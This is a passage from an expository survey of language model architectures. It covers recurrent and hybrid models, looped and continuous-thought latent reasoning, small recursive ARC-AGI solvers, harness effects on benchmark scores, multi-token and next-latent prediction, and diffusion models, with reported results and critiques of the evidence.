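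Traditional recurrent networks avoid the problem by applying a nonlinear function at every update, which lets one layer track any finite system. However, software cannot combine these updates in pairs, so training on long texts is slow.

All this assumes the model sees every swap. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent network can track five objects with a four-dimensional state when it knows each rearrangement. If it has only probabilities for the rearrangements, a full belief about the objects' order consists of a probability for each of the 120 possible orders.

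### Copying and looking things up

A model with a b-bit state can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two must leave the model in the same state, and it cannot then copy both correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. They also found that pretrained transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

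In practice, recurrent models fail well before their memory is full. Merrill, Li and colleagues gave small networks a list of bits and asked for the bit at one position. A transformer was almost always right, but a recurrent network scored 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would score 50%. Eight 16-bit numbers could hold 128 bits, so the difficulty was probably in learning how to store the list and find one item in it.

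Hybrid models address this by mixing recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Lahoti and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba-3 models and hybrids with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The first two columns below show their scores at extracting information from web pages and documents. The last shows how often the models found a sentence hidden in a text twice as long as their training texts.

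| Model | Web pages | Documents | Hidden sentence, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9% | 58.4% | 0% |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5% | 23.4% | 88.2% |
| Hybrid, five Mamba-3 layers per attention layer | 58.5% | 65.9% | 36.2% |
| Same hybrid with an extra normalisation step | 58.6% | 52.4% | 100% |

The transformer may have scored zero because of its method of encoding positions, which the hybrids did not use, so the result doesn't show that attention fails on longer texts. The last two rows also show how much a small design choice can matter.

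On standard language tests, which need little retrieval, the pure Mamba-3 model averaged 56.4% and the transformer 55.4%. A version of Mamba-3 that does more arithmetic each time it reads the state from memory reached 57.6%. A pure recurrent model can therefore score higher than a transformer on these tests while being much worse at finding a detail in a document.

### Hybrids against matched transformers

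The closest comparison at a larger scale is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two models from the Allen Institute for AI with about 7 billion parameters each. In the hybrid, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state can also fade. In pretraining, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's final accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens and so about half the computation.

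After a second stage of training, the hybrid scored 61.2% on mathematics and 43.1% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 59.8% and 36.6% for Olmo 3. It scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 on two other tests, of programming and mathematics. Part of its reported 14-point gain on texts of 64,000 tokens comes from a different method of adapting the model to long inputs. With the same method for both, the hybrid scored 76.9% and the transformer 70.9%, and the transformer scored higher on texts of 4,000 tokens.

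The second stage also differed in batch size and data, so Merrill, Li and colleagues ran stricter comparisons on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, changing only the architecture. They described the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are fitted to the results. With α and β fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The transformer would therefore need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to make the last term equally small. This is the most reliable difference they found. Their projection for much larger training runs also favours the hybrid, but its margin of error includes zero difference.

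Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid and the Mamba-3 models all learned by next-token prediction. Their results are therefore evidence that a different architecture can make this kind of training more efficient. They don't provide evidence that a model has to stop learning by prediction to improve.

The reason for the hybrid's advantage is less clear. In theory, the hybrid can solve problems that neither of its parts can solve alone. In one such problem, five variables each hold a position in a long list of bits, a program swaps the variables many times, and the model has to give the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. A transformer loses track of the swaps, and a recurrent network fails to retain the list. In small-scale tests, the hybrid was almost perfect at this task, but its accuracy fell to 57% on the hardest version when the researchers removed the negative eigenvalues.

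Merrill, Li and colleagues suggest that such abilities also help with ordinary text, because a model that can express more of the tasks in its data needs fewer examples to learn them. But removing the negative eigenvalues barely changed how efficiently their language models learned. If the gain in efficiency came mainly from tracking swaps, removing these eigenvalues should have reduced it. The researchers acknowledge that Gated DeltaNet may help for another reason, such as more stable training.

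In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) examined the two Olmo models' individual predictions to find where the hybrid did better. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun or main verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "of". The advantage almost disappeared on repeated phrases, which attention can copy from earlier in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at keeping track of which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

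This pattern suggests that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a document is about. This tracking is much less exact than following the cups, which may be why negative eigenvalues matter so little for ordinary text.

### What writing out the steps adds

The TC⁰ limit applies to a single forward pass. If a transformer writes out the order of the cups after each swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, which a shallow network can handle easily. That line then becomes input for the next pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of swaps.

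Merrill, Li and colleagues cite proofs that models with chain of thought can be Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough written steps. These proofs rely on the model looking up earlier text, which is another reason to include attention in a recurrent model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) argues that such hybrids can also use fewer written steps, and its limits on what transformers can do don't depend on the unproven claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

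Filler text helped Gemini in Greenblatt's tests, but it doesn't have the same effect as written reasoning. A fixed-depth transformer with filler can still solve only problems in TC⁰. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, do add sequential steps without writing them down.

A chatbot that writes out its reasoning can therefore solve problems that its network can't solve in one pass. Writing the steps takes time, though, and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

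### Inside recurrent and hybrid models

Pure recurrent models should be easier to study than transformers in one respect. They can use earlier text only through their states, apart from a short window of recent tokens in some versions, so replacing the states of every layer replaces almost all the information kept from that text. In a transformer such as Othello-GPT, later layers can recover the replaced information from other positions.

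A state can still be hard to read, as it was in the recurrent networks trained on grid walks. Recurrence also doesn't remove every weakness of transformers. In Detkov and Thomson's experiments, the state-space model needed the same change of training task as the transformers.

In hybrid models, researchers also have to work out what each component does. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) applies ablation to two small hybrids, one that alternates recurrent and attention layers and one that runs both side by side in every block. The paper uses a small ordinary transformer as a control, because switching off a component can damage any deep network.

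How the layers divide the work also depends on how training begins. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), researchers froze the recurrent layers' weights early in pretraining so that the attention layers learned first. The two kinds of layer then divided the work differently for the rest of training, and the models performed better. A layer that could in theory track a state or look up a word may therefore do neither in a trained hybrid if another layer learned those jobs first.

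## Models that reason in hidden states: loops and continuous thoughts

When a chatbot writes out its reasoning, each new token gives the network another pass through its layers. Each pass computes a vector of thousands of numbers, but the only new input to the first layer on the next pass is one token. Researchers have tried two main ways to give a model extra steps without having it write words, which is called latent reasoning. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A model with "continuous thoughts" uses the last vector it computed as its next input.

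### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into vectors, e. The middle four form the loop, R, and the last two, C, turn the result into next-token probabilities, p. For r loops:

s₀ = random numbers

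sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. Every loop receives the vectors e, so the network keeps access to the question. The random start encourages the loops to settle on the same result wherever they begin.

Huginn learned by ordinary next-token prediction on about 800 billion tokens, including a lot of code and mathematics. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so the model had to make useful predictions after few loops or many. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops. Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, the loops mixed the tokens' vectors until they were all the same. In the second, the network learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and did no better with 32 loops than with one.

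The successful model scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On easy science questions, it scored 34.9% with one loop, 57.2% with four and 69.9% with 32. Its scores with one loop hardly changed between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, so what it learned in that time depended on looping.

Users can set the number of loops or have the model stop when another loop barely changes its next-token probabilities. Geiping and colleagues found that stopping this way hardly affected the quality of conversations, although they had not trained the model to stop early.

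### Learning when to stop

The two Ouro models, from ByteDance and several universities, learn when to stop looping. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained them with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each loop runs through all of a model's layers. After each loop, a small "exit gate" gives the probability that the model stops there, given that it hasn't stopped earlier.

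Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three of four loops. The probability of stopping after the first loop is 0.2, after the second 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and after the third 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to the fourth. When the model is used, it stops once the running total of these probabilities passes a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop it after two loops.

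Training minimises this quantity at each token:

Σ pₜ Lₜ − βH(p)

Here pₜ is the probability of stopping after loop t, and Lₜ is the next-token loss at that point. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, later loops would get more of the training signal and improve, and so be given still more probability, until the model always used every loop. In a second stage, the researchers froze the language model and trained the gate to continue only if the latest loop had noticeably reduced the loss.

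They began with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on MMLU and the 2024 AIME accuracy of a version of it fine-tuned to write out its reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.0% |

Most of Ouro's gain came from the second loop, and running more loops than it was trained with made the model worse. Reinforcement learning didn't help either, partly because the fast software for generating text is built for models in which every token takes the same path through the network.

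### The same parameters or the same computation

Looped models look best when compared with ordinary models of the same size. Geiping and colleagues trained a version of Huginn that ran its middle layers only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this version scored 1.8% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 9.0%. But 32 loops take roughly 15 times as much computation per token as a single pass. The comparison shows that extra computation helps a network of fixed size, but not whether a larger ordinary network would have scored higher with the same computation.

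Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model is competitive with Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model. It scored 90.9% on a mathematics test where Qwen3 scored 62.3%, and 74.6% on MMLU where Qwen3 scored 76.6%. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so Ouro uses more computation per token than Qwen3. But by a rough count of parameters, loops and tokens, training Ouro took less than a third of the computation used to train Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The two models were also trained on different data, which could explain much of the difference in mathematics.

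Zhu and colleagues' fairest tests gave small networks an artificial task: evaluating nested sums and products modulo 23 without writing out any steps. On the longest problems, an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8% right, while three layers looped four times, using the same amount of computation, got 92.2%. The advantage depended on the number of layers and loops, since six layers looped twice got only 35.1%.

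In another artificial task, looped and ordinary networks memorised facts about invented people, and both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping therefore seems to help a model combine facts but not store more of them. This makes sense for two-hop questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, because a looped network that has found the spouse can return to the layer that stores her birthplace.

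At equal computation, a looped model has fewer parameters than an ordinary one, and so probably room for fewer facts. In the design used by *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a model with eight loops has about 31% of the parameters of an ordinary model of the same width. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) acknowledges that adding parameters can beat adding loops when the training budget is fixed. It proposes a recipe to overcome this and applies it to models with up to 20 billion parameters.

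*Parcae* (2026) considers developers who can't add parameters, perhaps because the model must fit on a small device. In its experiments with up to 370 million parameters, the best number of loops grew in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power 0.40, and the best number of training tokens to the budget raised to the power 0.78. With ten times the budget, a developer would do best with about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens.

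Each loop also takes time, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the usual software stores a separate set of attention data for every loop. Ouro can avoid most of this extra memory use when generating text. Keeping only the last loop's data used a quarter of the memory and lowered its GSM8K score from 78.9% to 78.8%, while keeping only the first loop's data lowered it to 18.7%.

### Feeding the last vector back

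Continuous thoughts add steps at extra positions in the sequence instead of inside each token's computation. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) call their method Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode. At each step, the model feeds its final vector back as the input for the next position instead of choosing a word. After a set number of these thoughts, another marker switches it back to writing.

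The researchers trained GPT-2 to do this in stages. It first learned from problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until only the answer remained. The loss covered only the remaining text, so a thought had to help predict that text but didn't have to reproduce the step it replaced. The training stages fixed the number of thoughts at six for both tasks below. Using a classifier to decide when to end the thoughts worked about as well.

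This training is slow because each thought depends on the one before it. With six thoughts, the model needs seven passes in a row, whereas ordinary training processes every position at once.

Hao and colleagues compared several versions on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles where the model has to find a path through statements about invented categories. Pause tokens are filler, like the numbers Greenblatt put after his questions.

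| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Continuous thoughts, staged training | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Pause tokens, staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No extra tokens, staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, a model that went through the same training stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well as the model that used them, so nearly all of the gain came from the training. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that models reason better without words, though people often cite it as evidence. GSM8K is better evidence that the thoughts themselves help, because the model using them scored 10 points higher than one using pause tokens. It scored lower than a model that wrote out its reasoning, but used a third as many tokens.

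Hao and colleagues also argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model searches paths in parallel. When they made the model write after one thought in a puzzle, the most probable next category had a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, a category on a different path had a probability of 0.87. These results fit a parallel search, but a model that simply made uncertain predictions at first would produce the same pattern.

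### Intermediate results or placeholders

If loops carry out a calculation step by step, the intermediate results should appear before the answer. In 2 × 3 + 1, the 6 should become prominent in an early loop and the 7 in a later one. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this pattern in Huginn with the logit lens and a similar method that uses the model's own final layers. On 67 problems that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer usually ahead.

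The lenses can detect only results that the model stores in a form close to its output vocabulary, so Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden steps. Their stronger evidence against them is that extra loops helped Huginn little when it was stopped from writing out its working. It solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with 256. It scored much higher when it also wrote out its steps. Looping seems to have made each written step more reliable without replacing the writing.

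Zhu and colleagues compared the answers Ouro would give after different loops when judging whether two questions meant the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed only 36% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that it was really reconsidering. However, two random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% could arise if the model mostly answered "yes" after one loop and "no" after the other, without reasoning about any particular pair.

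A more direct test is to change the hidden steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to use either written reasoning or Coconut, then swapped the reasoning between MMLU questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it was given another question's written reasoning, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it was given another question's continuous thoughts. None of the four models lost more than 3.4 points from swapped thoughts. In further tests with deliberately biased answer options or misleading context, the Coconut models relied on these shortcuts.

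Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. That seems right for these models, but their training did little to encourage use of the thoughts. It used ProntoQA, a set of logic problems on which Hao's GPT-2 scored 99.9% after staged training without any thoughts. MMLU also depends heavily on recall. Swapping thoughts on GSM8K, where they improved accuracy, would be a fairer experiment.

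Other training methods constrain the thoughts more tightly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut alongside CODI, which trains a model's activations to match those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. This should make the thoughts more likely to contain the teacher's intermediate results, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses them.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

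The largest claims for looping are about networks hundreds of times smaller than these and their performance on ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025. It had 27 million parameters and no training on text, yet they reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, above the 34.5% of OpenAI's o3-mini. The model has two recurrent parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates only once every several steps. An outer loop sends the result back through the whole network to refine it. Wang's team credited the model's performance to the hierarchy of two parts, which they compared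 to fast and slow processes in the brain.

ARC Prize tested the model on private puzzles and measured scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then used public puzzles to test the effect of changing one part of the system at a time. An ordinary transformer of similar size scored within about 5 points of the hierarchical network, but adding one round of refinement in the outer loop raised the score by 13 points.

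Most of the remaining performance came from training on the test puzzles' own example pairs. A model trained only on these pairs scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Training on the examples is allowed because they are part of each question. But the network identifies a puzzle by a number it learned in training and doesn't read the examples when it answers, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

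Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed the hierarchy in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working vectors, updates the working vectors six times, then revises the answer and repeats. It solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A four-layer version solved only 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits when trained on only about 1,000 puzzles. ARC Prize scored the Tiny Recursive Model at 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

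At the time, 6.2% was respectable, since OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By July 2026, ARC Prize had measured 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the small models' scores are no longer evidence that general language models can't do this kind of puzzle.

They still show that repeated computation can replace a great many parameters when the task is narrow and its rules are exact. But a system with few parameters isn't necessarily cheap. ARC Prize put the cost of the Tiny Recursive Model at about $2 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. This cost arises because the network has to train on the puzzles before it can solve them. A general model costs far more to train, but that cost is spread over everything else it does.

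### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need. General models have improved on it even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for its successor.

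Those three scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested the same Astra weights with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's tools to keep the model's reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
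|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

So changing only the procedure raised the score at maximum effort by 36 points and lowered the cost from about $26,100 to $17,300. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

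OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The new settings kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

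Neither harness tests latent reasoning directly. In the standard harness, Astra tracked games in a written shorthand for coordinates, rules and planned moves. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps, but OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning as messages in the conversation history. Being hidden from users doesn't make those messages continuous thoughts, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description whether the network that produces them reuses its layers.

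## Text models trained to predict more than the next token

Loops and continuous thoughts give a network more computation before it predicts a token, but many of the models that use them still learn by predicting the next token. Some critics argue that next-token prediction is itself the problem, because errors build up as a model writes and because predicting one token at a time can prevent it from learning to plan.

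### Errors that build up

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of the argument about errors. If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the same calculation as for the Tower of Hanoi, with tokens in place of moves. With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability that all 200 tokens are correct is about 13%.

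The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions fit most text poorly. Errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model gets 20% of the tokens wrong in 5% of its texts and makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 95% of its texts contain no errors. The formula also treats every error as permanent. A model with a 1% error rate that corrects 90% of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and would get a 200-token text right 82% of the time.

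Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that the argument concerns only how a model generates text. It assumes that training has already produced an accurate next-token predictor. If so, a program that checks the model's output and backtracks might recover a good plan. Such a predictor is always possible in principle, because the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan object instead that training sometimes fails to produce one.

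### A choice between five branches

Bachmann and Nagarajan's example is a "star graph", in which several branches lead out from a centre. Suppose there are five branches with four nodes each. The prompt lists the 20 connections in random order, then gives the centre (node 7) and a goal at the end of one branch (node 31). The model has to write the path 7, 12, 40, 3, 31.

The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. Only one connection leads into 31, from 3, and only one leads into 3, and so on back to the centre. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must work out the whole branch before it can write 12.

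Training gives the model the correct path so far at every step, a method called teacher forcing. The model can then predict 40 by finding the connection that starts at 12. The same shortcut gives 3 and 31, so the model soon learns to predict these without using the goal. Only the first step requires the backward search, and a single right-or-wrong answer gives very little guidance for learning a search with several steps. The model ends up giving each of the five branches a probability of 0.2.

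Its next-token accuracy over the four steps is then (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 80%, but it finds the right path only 20% of the time. The pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues studied doesn't help here, because it relies on errors in later predictions and the shortcut removes those errors.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this result with small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, each trained on 200,000 examples. A model placed on a randomly chosen branch almost always followed it to the end, even if the goal was elsewhere. Models trained to write the path backwards learned the task, so the architecture could do the search, but the order of the training text had prevented it from learning how.

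This differs from LeCun's problem because the error comes at the first step and doesn't build up. A program could still find the path by having the model try branches until one reached the goal, which would take five attempts on average. But a problem with ten such choices in a row would have almost 10 million possible routes.

### How general the failure is

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that ordinary training failed even on a graph with nine nodes, then found several small changes that made the task learnable. These included hiding or replacing some of the path tokens that the model sees in training, asking for paths to nodes partway along a branch, and mixing graphs of different sizes. The last two changes leave the shortcut available, but Frydenlund argues that they help by giving the model easier versions of the same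 search to learn first. None of the methods worked well on larger graphs, and he argues that the task is a poor test of new architectures.

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), Trainin, Abend and colleagues trained transformers on the star graph task to predict every token, including the list of connections, instead of only the path. With up to 50 million examples, most of these models reached over 95% accuracy, while models trained only on the path failed. This contradicts the claim in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) that next-token training fails on this task even with enough data. Nobody has explained why predicting a randomly ordered list helps so much. Pretraining also covers every token of a text, so failures on the star graph are weaker evidence against ordinary pretraining than against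 training a model only on answers.

### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is to have the model predict several future tokens from the same position. Gloeckle and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 with a separate output head for each token. At the centre of the star graph, such a model has to predict 12, 40, 3 and 31 before it has seen any of them, so it can't use the shortcut. Node 3 is the easiest to work out because it comes just before the goal, and the model can then learn to continue backwards from there.

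*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds this backward method in small transformers trained to predict two tokens, and similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model on graphs with five branches. But the method is not reliable. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model with four extra heads failed on a graph with five branches of the same length. A model trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear, rather than the exact token at each position, solved it perfectly.

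Dubois reports that Gloeckle's method improved ordinary language models' results on a programming benchmark by 15% and that the Chinese company DeepSeek adopted it for its V3 model. He also describes future-summary prediction, a 2026 method by Mahajan and colleagues in which an extra head predicts a compressed description of the text to come, such as which words it will contain. This method improved performance on mathematics and reasoning in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

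Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, using two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Training a model to predict that A leads to E in two steps rewards any intermediate state that leads to E, including D. In their small linear model, this strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data and may be impossible.

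In transformers trained to find routes through random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one made the activations for routes with the same future more alike, as they should be in a good world model. But it also raised the total probability of illegal next steps from 0.5% to 1.5%. Zhong and colleagues reduced this to 1.0% by training the model's predictions of later tokens to match the activations it would have after seeing the intermediate steps.

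This correction had mixed results on the Manhattan taxi routes. For models trained to predict eight tokens, it raised the score for treating different routes to the same place alike from 0.114 to 0.143. Next-token training scored 0.108, and a perfect map would score 1. On one measure of telling different places apart, the corrected model scored 0.285, lower than the next-token model's 0.357. Neither model had anything close to a consistent map.

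### Predicting the next hidden state

Another approach is to train a model directly to form belief states, which Shai and colleagues found in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. The belief state transformer does this with two networks, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a cheaper method called NextLat. A small extra network f predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector, h, from the current one and the next token, x:

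ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training adds two penalties to the next-token loss. One measures the distance between the predicted vector ĥ and the real one, and the other measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from each vector.

We can see why this should help from Shai and colleagues' sequence, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The next-token probabilities are the same after "01" and "10", so a next-token model's final vector can be the same. But if a 0 comes next, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The extra network sees only the current vector and the new token, so it can predict the following token correctly only if the vectors for "01" and "10" already differ. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, the vector must be a belief state.

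NextLat solved nearly all star graphs from 200,000 examples, including graphs with seven branches, where the belief state transformer began to fail. Teoh and colleagues also tested it on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. An ordinary next-token model solved 33.1% of the problems, and the belief state transformer solved 42.3%. When predicting one extra step ahead, NextLat solved 54.8% and multi-token prediction solved 39.2%. With eight extra steps, the gap narrowed to 58.7% versus 57.3%.

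Part of the improvement on Manhattan routes came from more training. Teoh and colleagues made six passes through the random-walk data, while the original study made one. Their ordinary next-token model then produced valid routes 85% of the time even when random legal detours replaced three quarters of its turns. NextLat and multi-token prediction both reached 95%. On the test of whether a model continues two routes to the same place in the same way, NextLat scored 0.71 and the ordinary model 0.65.

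NextLat made little difference on ordinary text. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.8% on eight benchmarks with next-token training and 58.8% or 59.2% with NextLat, depending on the version. NextLat was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Its clearer benefit was generating text up to 3.3 times as fast as ordinary generation, because the small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check together. Multi-token models with the same training horizons were at most 1.9 times as fast as ordinary generation.

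### Filling in the blanks

Diffusion language models drop the left-to-right order altogether. In training, software hides a random share of the tokens, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all, and the model learns to restore them from the rest. Given "The ___ is in ___ Francisco", it would have to restore "bridge" and "San", using words on both sides. A common form of the loss is:

L = −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

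Here m is the probability of hiding each token, and the sum is over the hidden tokens. To write an answer, the model starts with every position blank. It predicts a token for each position, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats the process with those tokens visible.

Trainin and colleagues compared diffusion models with next-token prediction models on star graphs, using nearly the same small transformer for both. The diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and the gap grew with graph size. They filled in the path backwards from the goal, although nobody had specified that order.

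The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for order. Both kinds of model needed similar numbers of examples, whether the task was to write the path backwards or to name only the first step. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found a shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. That seems a little harsh, since working backwards from a goal is a sensible way to plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted their models to find that solution.

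Reordering the data also requires knowing the best order. In a second task, the path had a choice near each end and the prompt named a node in the middle. The diffusion model started at that node and worked outwards in both directions. A next-token model could presumably learn the same order if its training text used it, but it wouldn't find it by itself.

Writing out intermediate steps has a similar limitation. Frydenlund's models easily learned to write the path backwards as a first draft when the training data included examples of this. When they could list the nodes in any order, they did not learn to use the backwards order, even though it was the easy one.

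Diffusion models can generate text quickly by filling several blanks in one pass, but the model then chooses those tokens without seeing the others. With two blanks for a city, it might take "San" from San Francisco and "York" from New York. On paths of 20 nodes, Trainin and colleagues measured how often the model got each node right:

| Nodes filled in per pass | Average accuracy per node |
|---|---|
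| 1 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 35.6% |

Filling in two nodes at a time halves the number of passes with almost no loss in performance, but the method fails with only slightly more. Developers often generate long texts in blocks, and a model working on an early block can't start from a goal in a later one. When Trainin and colleagues split a path into two blocks, the model filled in the first block from left to right.

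### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which training text states a single fact can also affect whether a model can recall it. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. If the training text says "Dana's parent is Ines", a next-token model learns to predict "Ines" after "Dana", but the sentence doesn't train it to predict "Dana" from "Ines". A diffusion model is sometimes trained to fill in "Dana" when "Ines" is visible, so it is trained in both directions.

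The two objectives do teach different things, but text that states the fact both ways can give a next-token model the same practice. Detkov and Thomson's experiments with different wordings also showed that next-token training can sometimes teach a model to reverse a relation. The curse applies only to facts recalled from a model's weights. If the sentence about Dana is in the prompt, attention can find it from either name.

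### Diffusion models at full size

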